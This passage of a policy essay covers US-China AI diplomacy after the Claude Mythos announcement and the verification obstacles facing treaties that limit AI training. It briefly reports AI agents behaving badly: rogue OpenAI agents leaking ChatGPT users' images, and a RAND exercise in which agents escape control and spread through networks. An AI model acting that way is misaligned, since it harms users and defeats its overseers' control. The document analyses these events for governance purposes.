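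R1 gave the Trump administration a better argument for what it already wanted to do. In July 2025, the administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which included evaluating Chinese models for signs of Communist Party influence. Three days later, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. Both governments were giving other countries a reason to use their technology, without offering to limit their own developers.

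Multilateral work continued at a lower level. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States signed a declaration along with China, Britain and dozens of other countries. The declaration mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits, and the American delegation repeated that it rejected global governance of AI. Because the text was voluntary and required nothing of the United States, the signature was weak evidence of a return to cooperation after Paris.

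### What Claude Mythos showed about software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company had used Mythos to look for flaws in widely used software, and it had found thousands of serious ones that nobody had reported before, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone undetected for 27 years. In some cases, the model also wrote, without human help, working code to exploit a flaw.

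"Thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Security experts working for Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic could not publish most of the details because maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws and attackers could have exploited them.

The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But the simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, so the test was weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against well-defended targets.

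Anthropic gave only a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos, including large software companies, so that they could find and repair software flaws before others built similar models. Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos came to officials' attention when hardly anyone could try it. That April, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. Stan reports that at the start of September the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial regulators, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

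Mythos was a real example of the flaw-finding model described in the first section. American officials concluded both that they should talk to China about such models and that the United States had to stay ahead.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Bessent then described a planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The leaders also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reported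 few major new deals of any kind.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China shared this position and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail, as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported. But Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

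China and the United States agreed on two modest measures. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list also includes a tariff arrangement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The White House announced the same two AI measures but called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, though the Chinese ministry's list uses "AI" throughout.

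On 29 September, three days after the two governments published their lists, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Under that position, the two governments could still discuss risk but could not agree on a shared safety standard.

Bessent sounded more ambitious before the next meeting. On 10 November he said in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing a common safety standard. Exchanging methods would not oblige anyone to use them, but it could help the two sides recognise each other's tests later.

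Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted they had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he told the assembled leaders the United States opposed global regulation of that kind.

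In the shorter Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not mention minimum guardrails, an agreement on military AI or a session of the new dialogue.

The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much weaker, because an officer could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose every target for the rest of the day.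 More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

| Measure | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors, May | Announced by Bessent | Not on the September list | Which models, and what each side must do |
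| Regular dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | Agenda, and whether it can agree on anything |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What triggers an alert, and what it must contain |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump's phrase to NBC | Not in Xinhua's report | What "minimum" means |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Described by Bessent | Xi's general call for human control | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

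None of these measures is binding or limits what a company may train or release. Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' accounts, which makes them the safest to rely on. The protocol was the first idea to emerge after Mythos and the best suited to it, so its absence from China's September list is disappointing. It may have become part of the dialogue, or the two governments may have failed to agree on a text.

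The next meeting is the summit of the G20, a group of the largest economies, which the United States is due to host in Miami in mid-December. Washington spent the autumn asking the other members not to create new institutions for governing AI, as Stan reports, while Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the American government had already cut back the G20's agenda by July and regarded the summit largely as a backdrop for another meeting between Trump and Xi. As of 5 December, neither government had published rules for the incident channel.

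### What would set off an alert

Washington and Beijing have not said what counts as an AI incident for their new channel. That makes it different from the Cold War hotline, to which some people have compared it, since American and Soviet leaders knew what a missile launch was. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify an alert or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's speech in November specified only "serious incidents".

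Mythos is a good test of possible definitions. If the channel had existed in April, the United States could have alerted China that an American model had found thousands of flaws in software that both countries use. Under a definition based on harm, like the one in California's law, there would have been nothing to report. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would have covered the case, but American officials would have had to decide how much to disclose. A full list of unrepaired flaws would have helped Chinese hackers, while a general warning would have added little to Anthropic's announcement.

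The channel would be more useful if AI agents escaped control and spread through networks in both countries, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. If Beijing quickly told Washington that it was under attack too, that might keep Washington from retaliating against the wrong party. Beijing would have to include technical evidence that the Americans could check, because a government that had launched the attack would also deny responsibility.

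In the United States, the developer of an escaped agent might have to tell a state office in California or New York, but the people operating a channel to Beijing are federal officials, who can only pass on what they know. A usable agreement would therefore need domestic rules on who reports to whom and how fast. It would also need to cover the period when a company suspects an incident but has not confirmed it, because a warning would do the most good then.

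Solving these problems is much easier than limiting training. The nuclear notification convention offers a model for the wording. The two governments could show that they take the channel seriously by publishing a one-page list of triggers and holding a drill, neither of which would slow down any company.

### Did Mythos cause the talks?

There is a reasonable case that Mythos helped bring about talks between the US and China. Trump's administration held no official dialogue on AI with China in 2025. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and within six weeks the two governments had agreed to start one. Bessent, who had been worrying about what the model could do to banks, became the main American voice on AI talks with China. The protocol he described in May concerned non-state actors, who are most likely to benefit if a model like Mythos leaks. According to the Washington Examiner, Reuters reported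 in July that the talks would take place in September and cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models.

But Trump and Xi had planned to meet before Mythos appeared. When they agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said he would visit Beijing the following spring. Their 2026 meetings were largely about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit opens by promising stability and confidence for businesses and consumers, and commentators at Fudan University recall that debate before that summit centred on whether Nvidia's chief executive would join the delegation. In September, the leaders extended the truce by two months, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Because the two governments wanted a good atmosphere but could not settle their tariffs,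 they had an obvious reason to announce a dialogue on another subject, such as AI.

Most of what China agreed to was not new for China either. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which called for keeping AI under human control, and China took part in the Geneva talks the following year. The understanding on military AI extends the one that Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons 17 months before Mythos to more kinds of decision, but it is vaguer. Much of what happened in 2026 thus returned the two countries to where they had been at the end of 2024, with an incident channel added, and the change that needs explaining is mainly in the American position.

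American officials have cited their lead in AI as one reason for confidence in dealing with China. In August, Trump said that the United States was "way ahead of number two" (The Morung Express, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that feels secure in its lead can take the risk of talking, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a large lead makes the leader more careful. Chinese state media claimed instead that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

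Both accounts are flattering to the people giving them, and neither government has released records that would settle the matter. If American confidence mattered, Mythos may have helped by strengthening the American lead as well as by frightening people. That would be unwelcome to anyone hoping for an agreement on equal terms, because the next jump could just as easily come from China and remove that confidence.

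Events in the autumn came too late to have started the talks, though they may have shaped them. Several AI agents misbehaved in public that September. The day before the governments published their results, Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Resignations over safety at AI companies added to the pressure. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Such a channel is a more natural response to escaped agents than to a model that its developer had kept restricted. Reporters were also thinking about incidents. The first question in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript from 29 September, was who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking.

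Mythos probably helped get AI risk onto the agenda of meetings that would have happened anyway and influenced the early focus on criminals and terrorists. The evidence that it led to the incident channel is weaker. There is hardly any evidence that it made either government more willing to limit its own developers. Even the American executive order in June on early access to new models was voluntary.

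Trump's statements shifted slightly. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in November he favoured minimum guardrails. This might be the beginning of a change, or just one remark in an interview, as he promised on the same day to block strong regulation. In the same week, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips. Cooperation on warnings therefore grew at the same time as competition over the technology.

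In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the policy window was open. OpenAI would have to comply with new rules, but it also had good reasons to want to influence them, since a standard based on its existing practices would cost it little and might burden smaller rivals. Its statement is better evidence of how an experienced lobbying organisation judged American politics than of what governments would sign. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had widespread attention and several proposals were available. The politics favoured a hotline but, in Washington, clearly did not favour binding international rules.

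### What three cases cannot prove

The three releases were followed by agreements of some kind, but a comparison of dates makes the connection look stronger than it is.

| Release | First international result | Time taken | Was the meeting already planned? | Who had a new legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Bletchley Declaration | 11 months | No | Nobody under the declaration; developers later under the EU AI Act |
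| DeepSeek R1 | Paris statement, without the US and UK | 3 weeks | Yes | Nobody |
| Claude Mythos | Agreement in Beijing to start talks | 5 weeks | Yes | Nobody |

The two quick results came from meetings that officials had arranged before the release. Bletchley is the only one of the three meetings that a sudden advance in AI may have caused, and even in that case GPT-4 and the experts' warnings came between ChatGPT and Sunak's announcement.

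Diplomats now meet about AI so often that almost any model release will seem to lead to a meeting. From November 2023 to November 2026, there were at least eight different months with a global AI summit or a high-level meeting between the United States and China that dealt with AI. A model released on a random day in those three years would have had about an 83% chance of being followed by such a meeting within six months. The Paris and Beijing meetings both took place well within six months of the releases they followed.

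The United States signed the Bletchley declaration under Biden and refused to sign the Paris one under Trump, while China signed both. Because DeepSeek R1 was released on the day Trump took office, we cannot tell from three cases whether the change of president or the source of the advance explains the refusal. Advances by American companies may encourage agreement and advances by Chinese companies discourage it, or Biden may have liked such declarations and Trump not.

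The cases are also not independent, because officials in 2026 could use institutes, testing methods and diplomatic contacts created in response to ChatGPT. If Mythos had appeared in 2022, there would have been no British institute to test it and no earlier talks in Geneva to build on. Some of the apparent effect of Mythos may therefore be a delayed effect of ChatGPT.

People also remember these three releases because governments reacted to them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an important technical advance but did not lead to a summit or a crisis meeting, which suggests that technical progress alone is a poor predictor of diplomacy. A fair test would have someone who did not know what followed list large advances, then compare governments' positions before and after each one. It would also count refusals. Washington took the same position on global AI rules in New Delhi, two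 months before Mythos, and in Shenzhen, seven months after it.

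## Obstacles: checking compliance, rival interests and disputed definitions

Even if the United States and China both wanted a common limit on AI training, each would need to believe that the other was keeping to it. A secret training run is hard to detect because, unlike a nuclear test, it produces no explosion or fallout. Researchers have spent several years working out how inspectors could find one. They mostly think it is possible, but much of the equipment does not exist yet.

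### Six ways to catch a cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account. A developer or its government would first declare its large data centres and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared training took place as described
- the resulting model meets the rules
- the known data centres did no other large job on the side
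- there are no hidden data centres

A violator has to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks alone. Several layers together would be much harder to evade. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it seven times out of eight.

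| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip used | Anything on a chip whose security someone has broken | Better-tested designs, and chips that contain them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic, and links the tap cannot reach | The taps, software to interpret the samples, and redesigned hardware for full coverage |
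| Analog sensors | Power use and heat, alongside repeats of parts of the declared training | Jobs small enough to hide in measurement error, and faked training records | Sensors, secure computers for the repeats, and tests for fakes |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to reveal | A project with few, loyal staff | Protected channels and regular meetings with inspectors |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in what staff say | Staff who lie well | An agreed range of questions |
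| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked networks | A well-guarded project | Little for major powers, but other states must trust their findings |

Chips that record their own activity would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of how the chip produced each result. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that the inspected country may have designed and has had in its own buildings. Chip security has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

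The sensor layer works more like the accounting for nuclear material at a plant. Power meters show roughly how much computing the chips have done, and inspectors check whether the declared jobs explain the total. They also rerun random stretches of the declared training on a secure computer to see whether they get about the same result. If 10,000 chips each do 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, they perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If the inspectors' estimate could be off by 10%, a developer could hide about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence.

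A government hiding a training run may find people harder to control than chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and many people on a secret project of that size could tell an inspector about it. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. But a government could confine a secret project to a few closely watched loyalists, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the work.

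Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. One is a counter built into a chip to measure how much training the chip has done. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, inspectors could rely on them between 2032 and 2034. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues hope to save time by fitting the technology to existing chips, as they explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think this could take one or two years once the technology exists, provided that governments already know where the chips are.

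In work that Ansari describes, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if secret training runs were rare. If ten of 1,000 large jobs were secret training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag nine or ten secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

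Baker and colleagues suggest following up alarms by first asking for an explanation, then looking more closely at the suspicious site, and in an emergency demanding that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. The early steps mainly require experts from both countries who meet regularly and can settle misunderstandings. The new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing could provide them.

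Hidden data centres are harder to find when they are smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about four months.

### Promises that need less checking

Many rules need only some of this checking. For a cap on how many chips a country owns, inspectors would only have to look for undeclared data centres, not check what the chips were doing. If a company had to prove that it was serving customers the model it advertised, inspectors could check that model and ignore everything else. Limits on training are the hardest of these to check, because inspectors have to show that nobody anywhere has broken them.

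A duty to publish test results lies in between. Anyone can see whether a company has published them. An outside institute could repeat some of the tests to check whether the published results match the model on sale. But only the full set of checks could show that the company had no second, untested model on its servers.

A duty to report incidents is also hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily detect an incident that a company has hidden. Poor verification matters less here, however, because a state gains much less by hiding an accident than by training a forbidden model. In Fearon's model, with the values used earlier, a state that gains 10 a year by cheating will comply only if the other side would find out within about eighteen months, but a state that gains 2 a year will comply even if finding out would take almost seven years. Governments could therefore start an incident-reporting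 agreement with rather poor verification and improve it later, which would not be sensible for a limit on training.

### Two draft agreements

Two published drafts would have very different effects on frontier development. Scholefield and colleagues would let it continue unless examiners found a particular model too dangerous. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would stop frontier development, possibly for decades, because they think developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence.

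| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compute threshold that AI safety institutes set and revise | Monitoring above 10²² operations and a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Main duties | Audits of the model, the developer's security and its management; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Approval and inspectors on site for monitored training; no research that advances towards superintelligence |
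| Institutions | A network of safety institutes, and perhaps an international inspectorate | A council, initially of the United States and China, above a technical body |
| Hardware | Reports from chip sellers and cloud companies | Clusters larger than 16 H100s moved to declared sites within 120 days |
| Penalties | None specified; each state enforces the rules at home | Sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
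| Withdrawal | No stated procedure | 12 months' notice, after giving up large clusters |

Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold, so officials could update it quickly, but governments would be signing without knowing which of their companies the treaty covered. The earlier proposals they reviewed set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so the institutes could easily disagree about where to set it. Their list of provisions includes no penalty for a state that ignores an order to pause. The European officials in the crisis exercise found it hard to restrain a national champion even when its model was causing harm, and an order from foreign examiners would not make this easier.

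The proposal by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. A developer could not train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could not improve one with more than 10²³ operations. For training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing at the site, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

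The council looks like the weak point. It can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so China or the United States could block the inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's own council votes to stop it. Their draft would still let each country gather its own intelligence and take "protective actions" without the council's permission. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would be left with options ranging from sanctions to air strikes on a nuclear-armed state.

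Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, that their numbers are best guesses, and that AI methods needing less computing power could make it ineffective. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think the risk of authoritarian rule is greater without an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues worry that people may respond only to concrete harm. This is partly why they want incident reporting to start early, so that evidence of harm can build support for a treaty.

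Scher and colleagues outline a possible route to their proposed agreement in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, then set up secure communication and give each other advance notice of large training runs, and later accept limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Advance notice of training would be a bigger concession, because a rival would then know when to expect the next model.

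### A threshold that ages

Both drafts, like the European and American laws, use training compute to decide which models to regulate. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C / 6ᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the compute required still falls, but more slowly.

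| Years later | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After about 15 months at the faster rate, or 25 months at the slower one, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

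In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold in their legal definitions. Unless Anthropic counts operations differently from those laws, most of its 2026 models fall outside a definition that legislators wrote to cover the most capable ones. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have thought the thresholds still covered those models.

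A treaty body could keep lowering the threshold, and some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise it every couple of months. To keep the same abilities under regulation at the sixfold rate, the body would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and it would soon be supervising universities and small companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of sixfold annual improvements, they could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks.

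That is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But people can develop new ideas without a data centre, and millions know the basics of machine learning. A single idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

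An agreement could also base its trigger on what a model can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale for this. A given rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large or small improvement in ability, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. This would be a serious problem for a rule that banned models 20% more capable than today's. It is less serious for a rule about one named task, such as the 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos completed in a test, because examiners would only have to judge whether a model passed or failed.

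Capability tests have a different weakness. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so by the time a test shows a danger, the model exists and somebody could steal it. Using both triggers seems better. Developers who use enough compute would have to test during training, and the results would determine what they may do next. The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

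No such arrangement would hold back a given level of capability for ever. Baker and colleagues think verification could instead help governments understand the newest models and use them to build defences before similar models spread. An ageing threshold could be less of a problem for a treaty with that aim than for a permanent ban, as long as governments used the time to prepare.

### Leads and chips

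Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but even a joint limit would let the lagging side catch up.

The best reply is that a six-month lead is worth little unless the leader can turn it into a lasting one, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Under the draft agreement, the leader could also keep using and selling its existing models. Neither point will persuade officials who, like the boldest players in RAND's exercises, expect the first country that reaches a certain level of AI to dominate for decades.

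The United States protects its lead largely by controlling chips. Chinese labs had got round its export rules by using Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips in these data centres entirely. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit training compute was also meant to protect the American lead.

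On 16 October 2026, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying a listed model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An American institute could therefore still test a Chinese model over the internet, but it might need Beijing's permission to run a copy on its own computers, which some of the most thorough tests would require.

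But export controls also give the two governments something to trade, since Washington could relax its rules for data centres that accept inspection. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how buyers use chips could let American companies sell more of them while preventing the military uses that worry Washington. American officials also have a reason to want such checks. As Ansari points out, export controls don't let them see what happens to a chip after its sale.

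This trade becomes harder to make as time passes. Chip monitoring is practical largely because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and each new American restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. Ansari warns that production could stay this concentrated for only about as long as it takes to develop and spread the monitoring technology.

### Companies and their secrets

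Inspections put a frontier developer's most valuable property at risk, because it is a set of files that an inspector might copy. Companies have also used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation at home. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists turned members of Congress away from strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would hand America's lead to China.

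Secure hardware could partly address the worry about exposing secrets. The developer and the examiner would each put encrypted material into a machine that runs an agreed test and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. The method relies on the kind of chip security that researchers keep breaking, so it would probably reassure a company worried about commercial rivals more than one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

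Companies could even benefit from a common testing rule. A developer that wants another month for testing may be afraid to take it while its competitors are releasing models, and a rule that held everyone back for a month would remove that fear. The same argument would not persuade companies to accept a long halt, which would take away the future products that investors are paying for. The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues has much better prospects on this point.

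### Models that anyone can download

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and had published the weights of many of them, which no treaty can recall. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is meant to stop people from substantially improving old models, but someone with 16 H100 chips could reach its limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks without inspectors knowing, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation.

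An agreement could still cover future releases. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. If examiners test the closed models first, defenders have those months to prepare, as programmers did after Mythos. The delay helps only if they use it to fix the flaws such models can find.

China would have to make the larger concession, because its companies publish the best open-weight models and have won users abroad by doing so. China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. Scher and colleagues suggest working with China on a narrower standard for open-weight models that could help someone make biological weapons. Such a standard would fit the protocol on terrorists that Bessent described in May.

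### What "safe" means, and how to test for it

Officials in different countries use the word "safety" for different worries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI also forbid content that threatens the state. American officials also worry about Communist Party influence in Chinese models. European law also covers harm to fundamental rights. A treaty that required "safe" models without defining the term would let each government comply by enforcing its own politics.

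Negotiators can often avoid disputes over definitions by regulating something measurable. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability no examiner could safely test. But their draft agreement also presumes that anyone who trains a model above its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training. A narrower agreement could name a few dangers, such as help with nerve agents or attacks on power grids, and leave the rest to national law.

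Governments would then have to agree on how to test for those dangers. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers still call this work an art. Rephrasing a question can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Righetti proposes tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted treaties of their own, would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. They admit that this isn't yet possible, so regulators who applied the rule literally would have to keep every frontier model off the market. But if examiners have to prove danger instead, a dangerous model may go on sale because they lack the proof.

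Governments can act before settling that argument. Auditors can already check who has access to a model's weights, whether staff feel able to report problems, and whether the company has rehearsed an emergency. Scholefield and colleagues would start with such audits, which are similar to work nuclear inspectors have done for decades. The audits show whether a company is likely to notice and deal with a problem, which is useful even when nobody can say how dangerous its model is.

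### States outside the deal

An agreement between only the United States and China would last until a third country caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would probably happen within a couple of years. They propose denying advanced chips to countries that stay out and offering members security and access to computing power. Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions could add to the pressure. But this approach depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary, and efficiency gains reduce the number an outsider needs each year.

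Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to a solution from nuclear diplomacy. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. It could accept inspections of its chip factories in a similar way.

Negotiations that include everyone from the start can be very slow. In 2013, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons decided to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. They work by consensus, so any member can hold up a text. They did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft the rules, and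 governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

ChatGPT appeared about nine years into those talks, and drones transformed the war in Ukraine while the talks continued, but neither visibly sped them up. The same convention's members did reach consensus in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had come to depend on them. The longer delay over autonomous weapons suggests that agreement is hardest when major powers want the technology themselves.

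Governments can leave a slow forum and negotiate elsewhere. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban on landmines, a group led by Canada negotiated one separately in little more than a year and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still did a lot of good because many other countries had used mines. Few countries outside the United States and China can train a frontier AI model, however, so a fast treaty without those two would restrain hardly any of the leading developers.

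### What another jump would change

A sudden advance in AI would probably help most with disputes over definitions and tests. Once officials have seen a model break into a bank's network, they can write a rule about such break-ins and argue less over what "safety" means. Companies would find it harder to dismiss the danger, and governments might fund verification research. Outsiders might also take the risk more seriously, especially if the model threatened systems they all use.

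Baker and colleagues cite the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can cooperate quickly when a threat is large enough. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to cut off money to terrorists. But the order didn't require any of the Council's permanent members to give up something it wanted, whereas a limit on their own AI developers would require that of the United States and China.

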